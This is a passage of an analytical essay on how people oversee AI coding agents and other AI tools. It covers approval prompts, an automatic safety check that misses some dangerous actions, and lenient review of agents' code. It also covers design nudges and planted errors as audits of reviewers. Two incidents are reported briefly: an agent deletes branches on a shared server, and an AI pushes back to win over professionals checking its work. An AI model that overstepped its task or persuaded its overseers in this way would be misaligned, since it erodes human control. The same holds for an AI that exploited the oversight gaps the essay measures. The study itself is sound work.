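Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A less favourable explanation is that experienced users have stopped looking at individual steps and react only to obvious problems.

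The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users challenge the agent more often overall, because people who approve everything automatically can object only by interrupting. Suppose that users who still get permission prompts see five per turn and refuse 3% of them. In 100 turns, new users would refuse 12 prompts and interrupt 5 times, for a total of 17 challenges, while experienced users would refuse 9 and interrupt 9 times, for a total of 18. With ten prompts per turn, the totals would be 29 for new users and 27 for experienced users. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts people saw, so it is unclear which group challenges the agent more often.

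Many interruptions aren't objections to a mistake. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone.

New and experienced users may also have differed from the start. Automatic approval passed 40% at about 750 sessions. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may always have been more willing to let it run. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered newcomers towards approving each step.

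The published study lacks the data needed to distinguish these two readings. To get it, a company would have to identify the agent's mistakes and follow the same users, on similar tasks, as they gained experience. Users who are monitoring well should stop the agent soon after a mistake, before it does damage, and interrupt more often when the work is risky. Users who have lost vigilance would interrupt late, mostly after a visible failure, and would miss more of the errors that leave no obvious trace.

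One discouraging sign comes from requests that outside developers' software sent to Anthropic's models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But complex work isn't always dangerous, and approving it step by step takes longer, so less involvement could be reasonable.

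People who know their subject well also seem able to delegate more without losing control. In the 400,000 sessions, an expert's instruction set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. But the model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and how often they corrected it. Good supervision therefore counted toward being rated an expert, which makes the link between expertise and success less surprising.

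### Fewer interventions as results improved

Records from Anthropic's own staff better fit the hypothesis that people intervene less because agents make fewer errors. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same months. If employees had simply become careless, their results should have got worse.

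However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure appears to cover every session. Claude itself rated how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded, so a task with a defect that both the employee and Claude missed would count as a success.

The company also doesn't give the success rates, and the doubling alone doesn't show whether interventions fell in proportion to failures. If success on hard tasks rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell only from 90% to 80%, much less than interventions did. If it rose from 45% to 90%, failures fell by more than four fifths, which is more than interventions did.

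Such figures can also shift when the product's users or their tasks change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause. Users may also have gained trust or set more ambitious tasks. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that this may be because of the new users and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited work tasks.

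### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in 2026, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Later that year, in August, the company put the figure at 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic gives no sample or dates for either figure, so the change may partly reflect a difference in how it counted.

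The challenge rate could have fallen because there were fewer bad requests or because users became less careful. The prompts users saw also changed as they set up rules to stop certain requests from appearing. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules, such as allowing anything that starts with "python", let through practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

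The approval rate covers only the prompts that users still received. If a user sets a rule that removes requests they would always have approved, their refusal rate rises. If people who rarely refuse anything switch off their prompts, the average refusal rate among the remaining users rises. Both effects would raise the overall refusal rate, which instead fell from 7% to 3%. But new users keep arriving, and the company can change which actions need permission, so the fall can't be attributed to the agent's capability or to users' carelessness without knowing which actions the prompts covered.

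Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, thirteen times the rate for individual commands. A plan is written for a person to read, and the user knows better than the agent what the result should be. This fits the pattern in the 400,000 sessions, where people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

Concentrating on plans can be a good use of limited attention, since a mistaken plan wastes all the work that follows, but some dangers appear only in the details. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code kept alongside the main one). A plan to do this would have looked fine. But the agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

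### Automatic checks become the default

Anthropic responded to habitual approval by taking most of these decisions away from users. It first offered an optional "auto mode", in which an AI model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve its use. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans, except for people who had fixed a different setting. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

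In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit files within the project without approval. For riskier actions, such as running most commands, the checking model compares the agent's planned action with what the user asked for. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reviews whatever the first one flags. When the system blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

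In an early test, the system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the test couldn't include dangers that everyone had overlooked. Anthropic concedes that the system is "arguably a regression" for a person who carefully approves each action.

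The typical user may not be that careful. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

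This second comparison is less convincing than it sounds. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data. More importantly, people may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work, and Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to live systems. Sessions with manual approval could therefore contain more harm even if users reviewed them well.

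If one in every 1,000 actions were dangerous and the system performed as it did in the early test, then out of 100,000 actions it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without human review. About one in six blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions, so someone who reviewed only the blocked actions would have far more reason to pay attention than someone who had to approve every action.

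Under the new default, later records will also show far fewer refused commands because people see fewer requests, whether or not their vigilance changes. But for users who had switched off all permission checks, accepting auto mode adds oversight.

### Reviewing agents' proposed changes

People who never watched an agent work may still review its code at the end. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone responsible for the project can merge into the program or close without merging. Many projects publish their pull requests, including the full discussion, on the website GitHub. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents.

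Reviewers don't accept everything agents submit. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which used the part of AIDev from popular projects, 4,274 of 11,048 closed pull requests (39%) were rejected. No person commented on 1,249 of the pull requests, including some of the rejected ones, although a reviewer can read code without commenting. As with plans, some of the rejected changes may have been sound but unwanted.

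In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual reviewers become more lenient with practice. They followed 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
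| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

(The other reviews only left comments, without approving the change or formally asking for another version.)

A simpler comparison gives a smaller effect. The average reviewer approved 30.5% of pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

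Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had gained justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly, whereas these reviewers commented less. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because people mostly comment when they find a problem. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they read it as carefully as before.

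The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this is also weak evidence about how closely people reviewed the code, because a reviewer may have spent most of that delay on other work. The study did not record how long anyone spent reading or measure whether the code was good.

Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% to 41.7%, while approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% over roughly the same months. This rules out a general lowering of standards, but the same contrast would appear if the agents had improved, and developers updated all four of the main agents in the study during 2025.

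Approval rose with the number of agents' pull requests a reviewer had handled and hardly at all with the date, which is the best evidence that improvement alone doesn't explain the rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same result, even after accounting for the size of the change, but it uses the same dataset and so isn't independent confirmation. Each reviewer's experience also increases over time, which makes the effects of experience and date hard to separate. And someone who both directs and reviews an agent may learn to give it better instructions, so that the reviewer's experience improves the code itself.

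### More reviews, but perhaps lighter ones

In a longer set of records, by contrast, human review of agents' code became more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study by software researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, collected the full pull-request histories of projects that use agents. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' accepted pull requests without human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%. Projects seem to have accepted agents' code without review at first and later applied their normal rules to it.

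This could be true even if Yu and colleagues are right about habit. Yu's team studied the reviews that took place, while the Carnegie Mellon team counted how often reviews took place. Suppose a project reviews half of its agents' changes and each review catches 60% of errors, so that it catches 30% of all errors. If it later reviews 86% of changes but less careful reviewers catch only 45% of the errors in each, it will still catch more overall, about 39%. The periods also differ, since Yu's data end around the time the share of unreviewed merges began to fall.

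Deciding what counts as a review is difficult. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, whereas 21.5% of people's pull requests were examined only by their author. Independent review is more common for agents' code than for people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less common if they count as the author. The developer knows what the agent was supposed to do, which helps in spotting a misunderstanding, but may also want to see the work finished.

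Results also depend on who submits the code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person and an AI produced together closed without an explicit review, while only 1.3% of those by an AI alone closed without any comment or review. Developers may check their joint work before submitting it, and that work may be mostly easy changes. The AIDev dataset can't settle this kind of question because, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out, it doesn't distinguish agents that acted on their own from those a person called on.

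Studies also disagree about how much people discuss agents' code. The Carnegie Mellon team found less discussion of agents' code than of people's code, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found slightly more. Automatic comments from other software can inflate these counts if researchers don't remove them. Some human comments are also instructions to the agent, which is why *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates steering the agent from other kinds of review. A high comment count might mean that a reviewer examined the code closely or that the agent needed many attempts.

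There is even less evidence about successive generations of models. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every quarter, though the difference was negligible, and that merge times stayed about the same from one quarter to the next. If reviewers were increasingly approving newer models' work with less scrutiny, merge times might have fallen. But comparing quarters is a crude way to compare model generations, because the projects, the tasks and the mix of agents also change. Merge time also includes waiting, so reviewers could have halved their reading time without noticeably changing the total.

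### Human involvement inside AI companies

The companies that build the strongest agents also use them heavily, so their staff are an early example of people supervising more capable AI. At OpenAI, agents working without human help complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

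Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026, although AI wrote most of the production code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved".

The 88% figure measures participation, not scrutiny. A programmer who tells an agent what to build and accepts the result unread counts as steering it, while one who reads every line of a finished change and finds nothing wrong counts as neither steering nor contributing. A fall in the figure as agents improve would therefore show that the agents need less help, but not whether people still catch their mistakes.

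How people use agents may matter more for catching mistakes than how many changes they take part in. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once. A researcher who supervises five agents has to divide their attention, like the flight-simulator participants who had other tasks besides watching the gauges. This is true even if each agent makes fewer mistakes than the single agent the researcher used to watch.

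## Trials of ways to make reviewers think before they accept

Someone who supervises several agents can give little attention to any one decision, so designers have tried to make people think before they click "accept". This approach, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who are about to act on a first impression.

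### Waiting, clicking or answering first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 American adults pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient for 75% of the meals and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change that answer.

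| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was right (estimated) | – | 72% | 67% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The estimates in the third row follow from the other figures and the AI's 75% accuracy.)

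Forcing raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, though about half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion then chose another wrong ingredient. It also seems to have made people reject more good suggestions, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out as well. The two effects cancelled out. If forcing adds g points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and takes away l points when it is right, it improves accuracy overall only when the AI's error rate e is high enough:

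e > l / (g + l)

Here g is 19 and l is about 5, so forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that erred in 5% of cases, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. It would then be worth using only where a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a false challenge.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting. Participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would get used to a 30-second delay and spend it doing something else.

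Forcing also failed outright in a test cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with an AI's recommendations. None of three forcing designs reduced bias from the recommendations, and the designs did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Requiring people to use an AI can make them abandon a task. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, gave 3,793 adults problems that people often get wrong, such as whether to keep using a booked room after a better free one becomes available. In its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 94% of attentive participants without AI finished, in a median of about 6 minutes. When participants had to message an AI that asked them to reflect instead of giving answers, 65% finished, in almost 10 minutes. Most of the drop in completion came from having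 to use an AI at all, since only 70% finished when they had to message an ordinary AI that gave direct answers.

Among the people who stayed, the reflective AI was not clearly better than the ordinary one. Only the ordinary AI significantly reduced the influence of money already spent. The groups did about equally well on follow-up problems without AI, so any benefit did not carry over. The study didn't test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, but a company that adds similar friction to a review tool could lose many of its users.

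### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An independent first answer gives the reviewer something to compare with the AI's. Its usefulness depends on who is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time alone and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. Over 1,000 cases, the two will disagree as follows, leaving aside cases where both are wrong:

| | AI errs in 25% of cases | AI errs in 5% of cases |
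|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 200 | 40 |
| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 150 | 190 |
| Share of these disagreements in which the AI is wrong | 57% | 17% |

With the stronger AI, a disagreement is usually the reviewer's own mistake. Answering first still flags 40 of the AI's 50 errors, but the reviewer needs another way to tell them from the 190 false alarms. Answering first also requires the reviewer to do the whole task, which defeats the purpose of using an agent that writes code for hours.

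In the heart-sound trial described earlier, answering first gave no protection against a failing AI. A more elaborate version did better in a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and the AI assess each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians who used AI as either a first or a second opinion diagnosed better than those with conventional resources, but that clinicians and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. Clinicians can diagnose better by following good advice as well as by catching errors, so this result is weak evidence about how often they caught the AI's errors.

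Another option is never to show reviewers the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw the AI's two best answers became much more accurate on questions the AI had got right, but made no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when the researchers split questions into smaller ones, which people answered without seeing the AI's answers. Objecting may still achieve little on hard questions, since people in the same experiment who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29% of the time.

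### Questions about an agent's plan

Coding agents and other AI tools often present a plan before doing the work, and a plan is short enough to ask questions about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated.

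One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of each plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. The first group accepted the fewest flawed plans and the second accepted the most, and the difference between them was significant. The paper's abstract recommends the assumptions exercise for reducing overreliance, but no group differed significantly from the control group, so the trial doesn't show that the exercise helps people catch more flawed plans than ordinary review does.

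In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. But in that analysis people were also more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted results, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The control group may also have been unusually careful, because everyone had to rate each plan twice and write feedback on it, which ordinary users who click "approve" don't do.

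Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. One of 12 people interviewed separately complained that the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process". Each participant took part for only about an hour, so the results don't show whether the exercises would become routine with longer use.

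A tool can also require approval without asking any questions, but this only ensures that someone clicks to approve. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a literature-review tool that stops at several points until the user approves its work. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users expressed high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. This was a survey with no comparison group, and it didn't record what users had checked.

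### Nudges for physicians

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forcing anyone to pick a particular option. Qazi and colleagues had earlier found that flawed ChatGPT suggestions lowered physicians' diagnostic scores, and they then designed a randomised trial of two nudges. According to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, physicians assess six fictitious cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The nudge group also sees a reference point for the model's overall accuracy and a colour on each case showing how far to trust the recommendation. The control group sees only the recommendations. FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* lists a planned enrolment of 50 physicians in Lahore, all with at least ten hours' training in using language models.

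The registration describes the trial's design but gives no effect sizes. If half of the cases contained wrong advice, each group of 25 physicians would judge 75 wrong recommendations in total. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 16 percentage points between the groups' catch rates, so a moderate benefit could go unnoticed.

A large benefit would also need careful interpretation. If the colours marked the planted errors as doubtful, physicians could catch those errors by following the colours instead of the advice. They would be no safer when the model was wrong but the colour indicated high confidence. Because the same physicians receive both nudges, the trial can't show which nudge works. It uses a newer model than most experiments of this kind, but six cases in one sitting can't show whether physicians would still notice the colours after several months.

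### Accountability and rewards

Reviewers might check more carefully if they had to answer for the result. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability did not improve the performance of the professional pilots described earlier. Pilots may already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. Both experiments used simple cockpit automation in short sessions, so neither shows how people would supervise a highly capable AI system for months.

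Money is another way to make errors matter to the reviewer. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI rarely declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident.

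When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people consulted and followed the AI less, gave more accurate answers and declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people who had no AI. The gain in accuracy suggests they did more than reject advice indiscriminately. But because the AI was always wrong, the experiments could not measure how much good advice people would have rejected under the same incentives.

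Incentives did little to help the people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, who had to check answers on law and medicine without knowing the subjects. Incentives should help people who could check an answer but don't bother.

### Training that includes failures

Teaching students about typical errors had only a limited effect in Skitka's cockpit simulation, but experiencing a failure may be more persuasive than hearing about one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. More thorough checking does not necessarily increase the share of errors caught by the same amount.

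The effect of seeing an AI fail may also fade, as it seemed to after a single correct result in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. This could be a serious problem for people who work with strong AI, because a trainee who sees three failures in an hour of practice may then do weeks of real work without seeing another, and gradually stop expecting one.

Medical schools have begun to teach students about these risks. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. It also notes little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training.

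### Explanations and confidence displays

Many AI tools explain their recommendations so that people can spot bad reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested such explanations on 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which entries should advance. They worked alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with the same recommendations plus written reasons.

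Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially its rejections. When the AI gave reasons, evaluators followed its recommendations more often, but their decisions did not improve. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), evaluators followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones on subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement. Experts were as susceptible to this as non-experts. On factual criteria, the reasons made no significant difference.

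Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the study, which reports that the AI's explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which evaluators correctly reject bad advice. Evaluators who read the explanations turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Measured against the panel's judgments, the explanations lowered the catch rate. But those judgments are only a rough measure of truth, particularly for subjective criteria, where competent evaluators can disagree. The versions also differ on whether explained advice helped evaluators do better than they did without AI. The 2025 paper reports that both explained and unexplained advice helped, while the newer version reports that only unexplained advice did.

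Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's factual grounds for rejection overruled it more often. Closer reading may have exposed weak reasons, or people who had already decided to disagree may have been looking for ways to justify it.

Extra detail can lower the catch rate and still improve decisions on average. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Two of them compare as follows:

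| | Plainer display | Richer display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that people rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct advice that people rejected | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Correct decisions overall (estimated) | 61.8% | 66.9% |

(The last row assumes that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a correct decision.)

People with the richer display followed the AI more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Following it more often raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the richer display would raise accuracy by almost 9 points instead of 5, with the same drop in the catch rate. A company that judged explanations by average accuracy would therefore find them increasingly useful as its AI improved, even if they made reviewers worse at catching the remaining errors.

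A warning that the AI is unsure shows people which answers to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. In Buçinca's experiment, however, people who saw the AI's explanations, plus its confidence when it was uncertain, did no better than those who saw only the explanations. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study saved time on cases where the AI was confident, but they saw carefully adjusted probabilities for every statement.

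### Making verification cheaper

Checking a route drawn through a maze is much faster than finding one. An explanation that works like the drawn route lets a reviewer confirm or refute the answer without solving the problem again. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefits. In five experiments with 731 people, as *AI Watchdog* summarises them, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

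Cheaper checks also remain worthwhile for longer as an AI improves. In the earlier example of a company that loses $2,000 per missed error, a $10 check paid off only when the AI's error rate was above about 0.7%. If better evidence cut the cost to $2 without making the check less effective, it would pay off at any error rate above about 0.14%.

Citations are the most common attempt to provide such evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They adopted correct recommendations 77% of the time when at least one source seemed to support the model's answer, compared with 34% when none did. But they resisted wrong recommendations less often when a source seemed to support them (35% of the time, compared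 with 92% when none did).

When a citation supported an answer, physicians agreed with the answer much more often and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not assign these citations at random. The physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, and those who had already accepted an answer may have been quicker to see support for it. Wrong answers with plausible sources may also be harder to recognise as wrong.

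Other evidence on sources is more favourable. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which explanations increased reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject more of its wrong answers. A source can expose an error if the reader opens it and finds that it contradicts the answer, but a source the reader notices without opening makes the answer look more authoritative. Visualisations carry the same risk. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing a model's answers back to the underlying data, cites an experiment in which even specialists trusted wrong outputs too much when the outputs came with helpful-looking visualisations.

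Reviewers who ask the AI for more evidence may get more persuasion instead. The HBS AI Institute describes research in which professionals tried to validate an AI's output, and the AI pushed back and tried to win them over. Test results shown beside an agent's code are harder to dispute, but tests can miss errors. The scheduling program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes passed its automatic checks.

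Breaking the work into parts gives reviewers more to check than a finished answer does. *AI Watchdog* cites research on data analysis in which users became better at verifying and steering the AI's work when it listed its subgoals and assumptions as separate items they could edit. For example, a reviewer can see that an analysis has excluded the wrong customers without recalculating the final figure.

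## Planted errors, audits and legal duties

A company that gives its reviewers citations, test results or a list of assumptions still has to check whether they catch the AI's errors. The company can get the challenge rate from its logs, but the catch rate depends on errors that may never be discovered. A quota of objections is a tempting shortcut, based on the assumption that a reviewer who never objects can't be paying attention.

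Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases and every reviewer must challenge at least 5% of outputs. A reviewer who checks 3,000 outputs will see about 30 errors but must make 150 challenges. A perfect reviewer would therefore have to challenge 120 correct outputs. A reviewer who picked 150 outputs at random would also meet the quota, but would catch only one or two errors. If the AI improved, the perfect reviewer would have to make more false challenges.

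Managers could instead watch for signs of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that employers could use such records for surveillance, and that the records become unreliable once reviewers have a reason to aim for a good score (Goodhart's law). For example, a reviewer who knows that the company times reviews can leave a page open for five minutes without reading it.

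### How to plant errors

Planted errors get around the problem because the organisation knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues call them "canaries" and propose that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They report no trial of this with AI agents. Several experiments described earlier planted errors for a single session, but doing it in everyday work takes more care:

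1. **Choose realistic mistakes.** The best models are errors the same AI has really made, especially ones that reviewers missed and someone discovered later. A second expert should confirm that each altered output is wrong.
2. **Insert them unannounced.** Reviewers can know that the organisation plants errors, but not where. If a computer gives every output the same small chance of alteration, finding one planted error gives no clue about the next.
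3. **Record catches and false challenges.** Someone who objects to everything will catch every planted error.
4. **Give feedback.** Reviewers learn soon afterwards what they caught and what they missed, and see the evidence they could have used.
5. **Remove what was planted.** The system holds back each altered output until the original has replaced it, whether or not the reviewer objected. A planted bug that reaches a company's payment software would do real damage.

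The false challenge rate takes fairly little work to measure, because an expert has to re-examine only the outputs that reviewers challenged. If reviewers object to about 5% of 3,000 outputs, the expert re-examines about 150, and the result is accurate to within about one percentage point. Measuring the catch rate without planted errors takes much more work, because someone would have to re-examine nearly all 3,000 outputs to find the 30 natural errors, and do it better than the reviewers did.

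### Threat images at airports

Airports have planted errors in this way for more than two decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's real bag. The machine then displays a message that the threat was fictional if the screener reported it, or that the screener missed it if they let the bag pass.

The practice has drawbacks. According to the US Government Accountability Office, American airports switched the system off after the attacks of September 2001 because officials feared that fictional threats would cause delays and panic. The government began restoring it in 2003 with a larger library of about 2,400 images.

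The best evidence on the method's likely benefits comes from tests with simulated bags. Real threats are rare, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues then tested remedies in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Several failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again.

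A 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues repeated the test with 125 newly trained American airport screeners. They first searched three blocks of bags with few threats and no feedback. In the next block, half of the bags contained a threat and the screeners received feedback. The last block again had few threats, and the screeners detected more threats in it than in the first three. Practice could explain part of that gain, because every screener did the blocks in the same order.

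These results support planting errors in bursts, with feedback. They don't show how many more real bombs or guns screeners find because of projected images. Real bombs are so rare that no airport could measure how often it catches them with and without the system. Looking for a gun in an X-ray image is a different skill from noticing that an AI's legal argument rests on the wrong statute, so the benefit may not be the same size for people checking AI output.

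### How many planted errors are enough

If a fraction p of n planted errors is caught, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If reviewers catch 15 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 32% to 68%. The organisation would not know whether they catch a third of errors or two thirds.

| Planted errors | 95% interval if reviewers catch half |
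|---|---|
| 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 30 | 32% to 68% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

Even reviewers who catch all 30 planted errors could be missing up to about 10% of such errors.

Detecting a decline in the catch rate takes more planted errors than measuring the rate once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50%, an organisation needs a little over 90 planted errors before the drop and as many after it. At 30 planted errors per 3,000 outputs, reviewers would have to check more than 9,000 outputs in each period. A small team could take a year to get the answer and might be using a different AI by then.

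Scores for individual reviewers are even less reliable. If ten reviewers share the 30 planted errors, each sees three. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will miss all three about one time in eight, so if all ten are that good, at least one will probably score zero by chance. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, likewise advised airports to pool data until they had a large enough sample, and to use a large library of representative threats. They also said scores should account for how hard each threat is to see, because a knife lying flat in an empty bag is easier to recognise than one seen end-on behind a laptop.

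### When planted errors mislead

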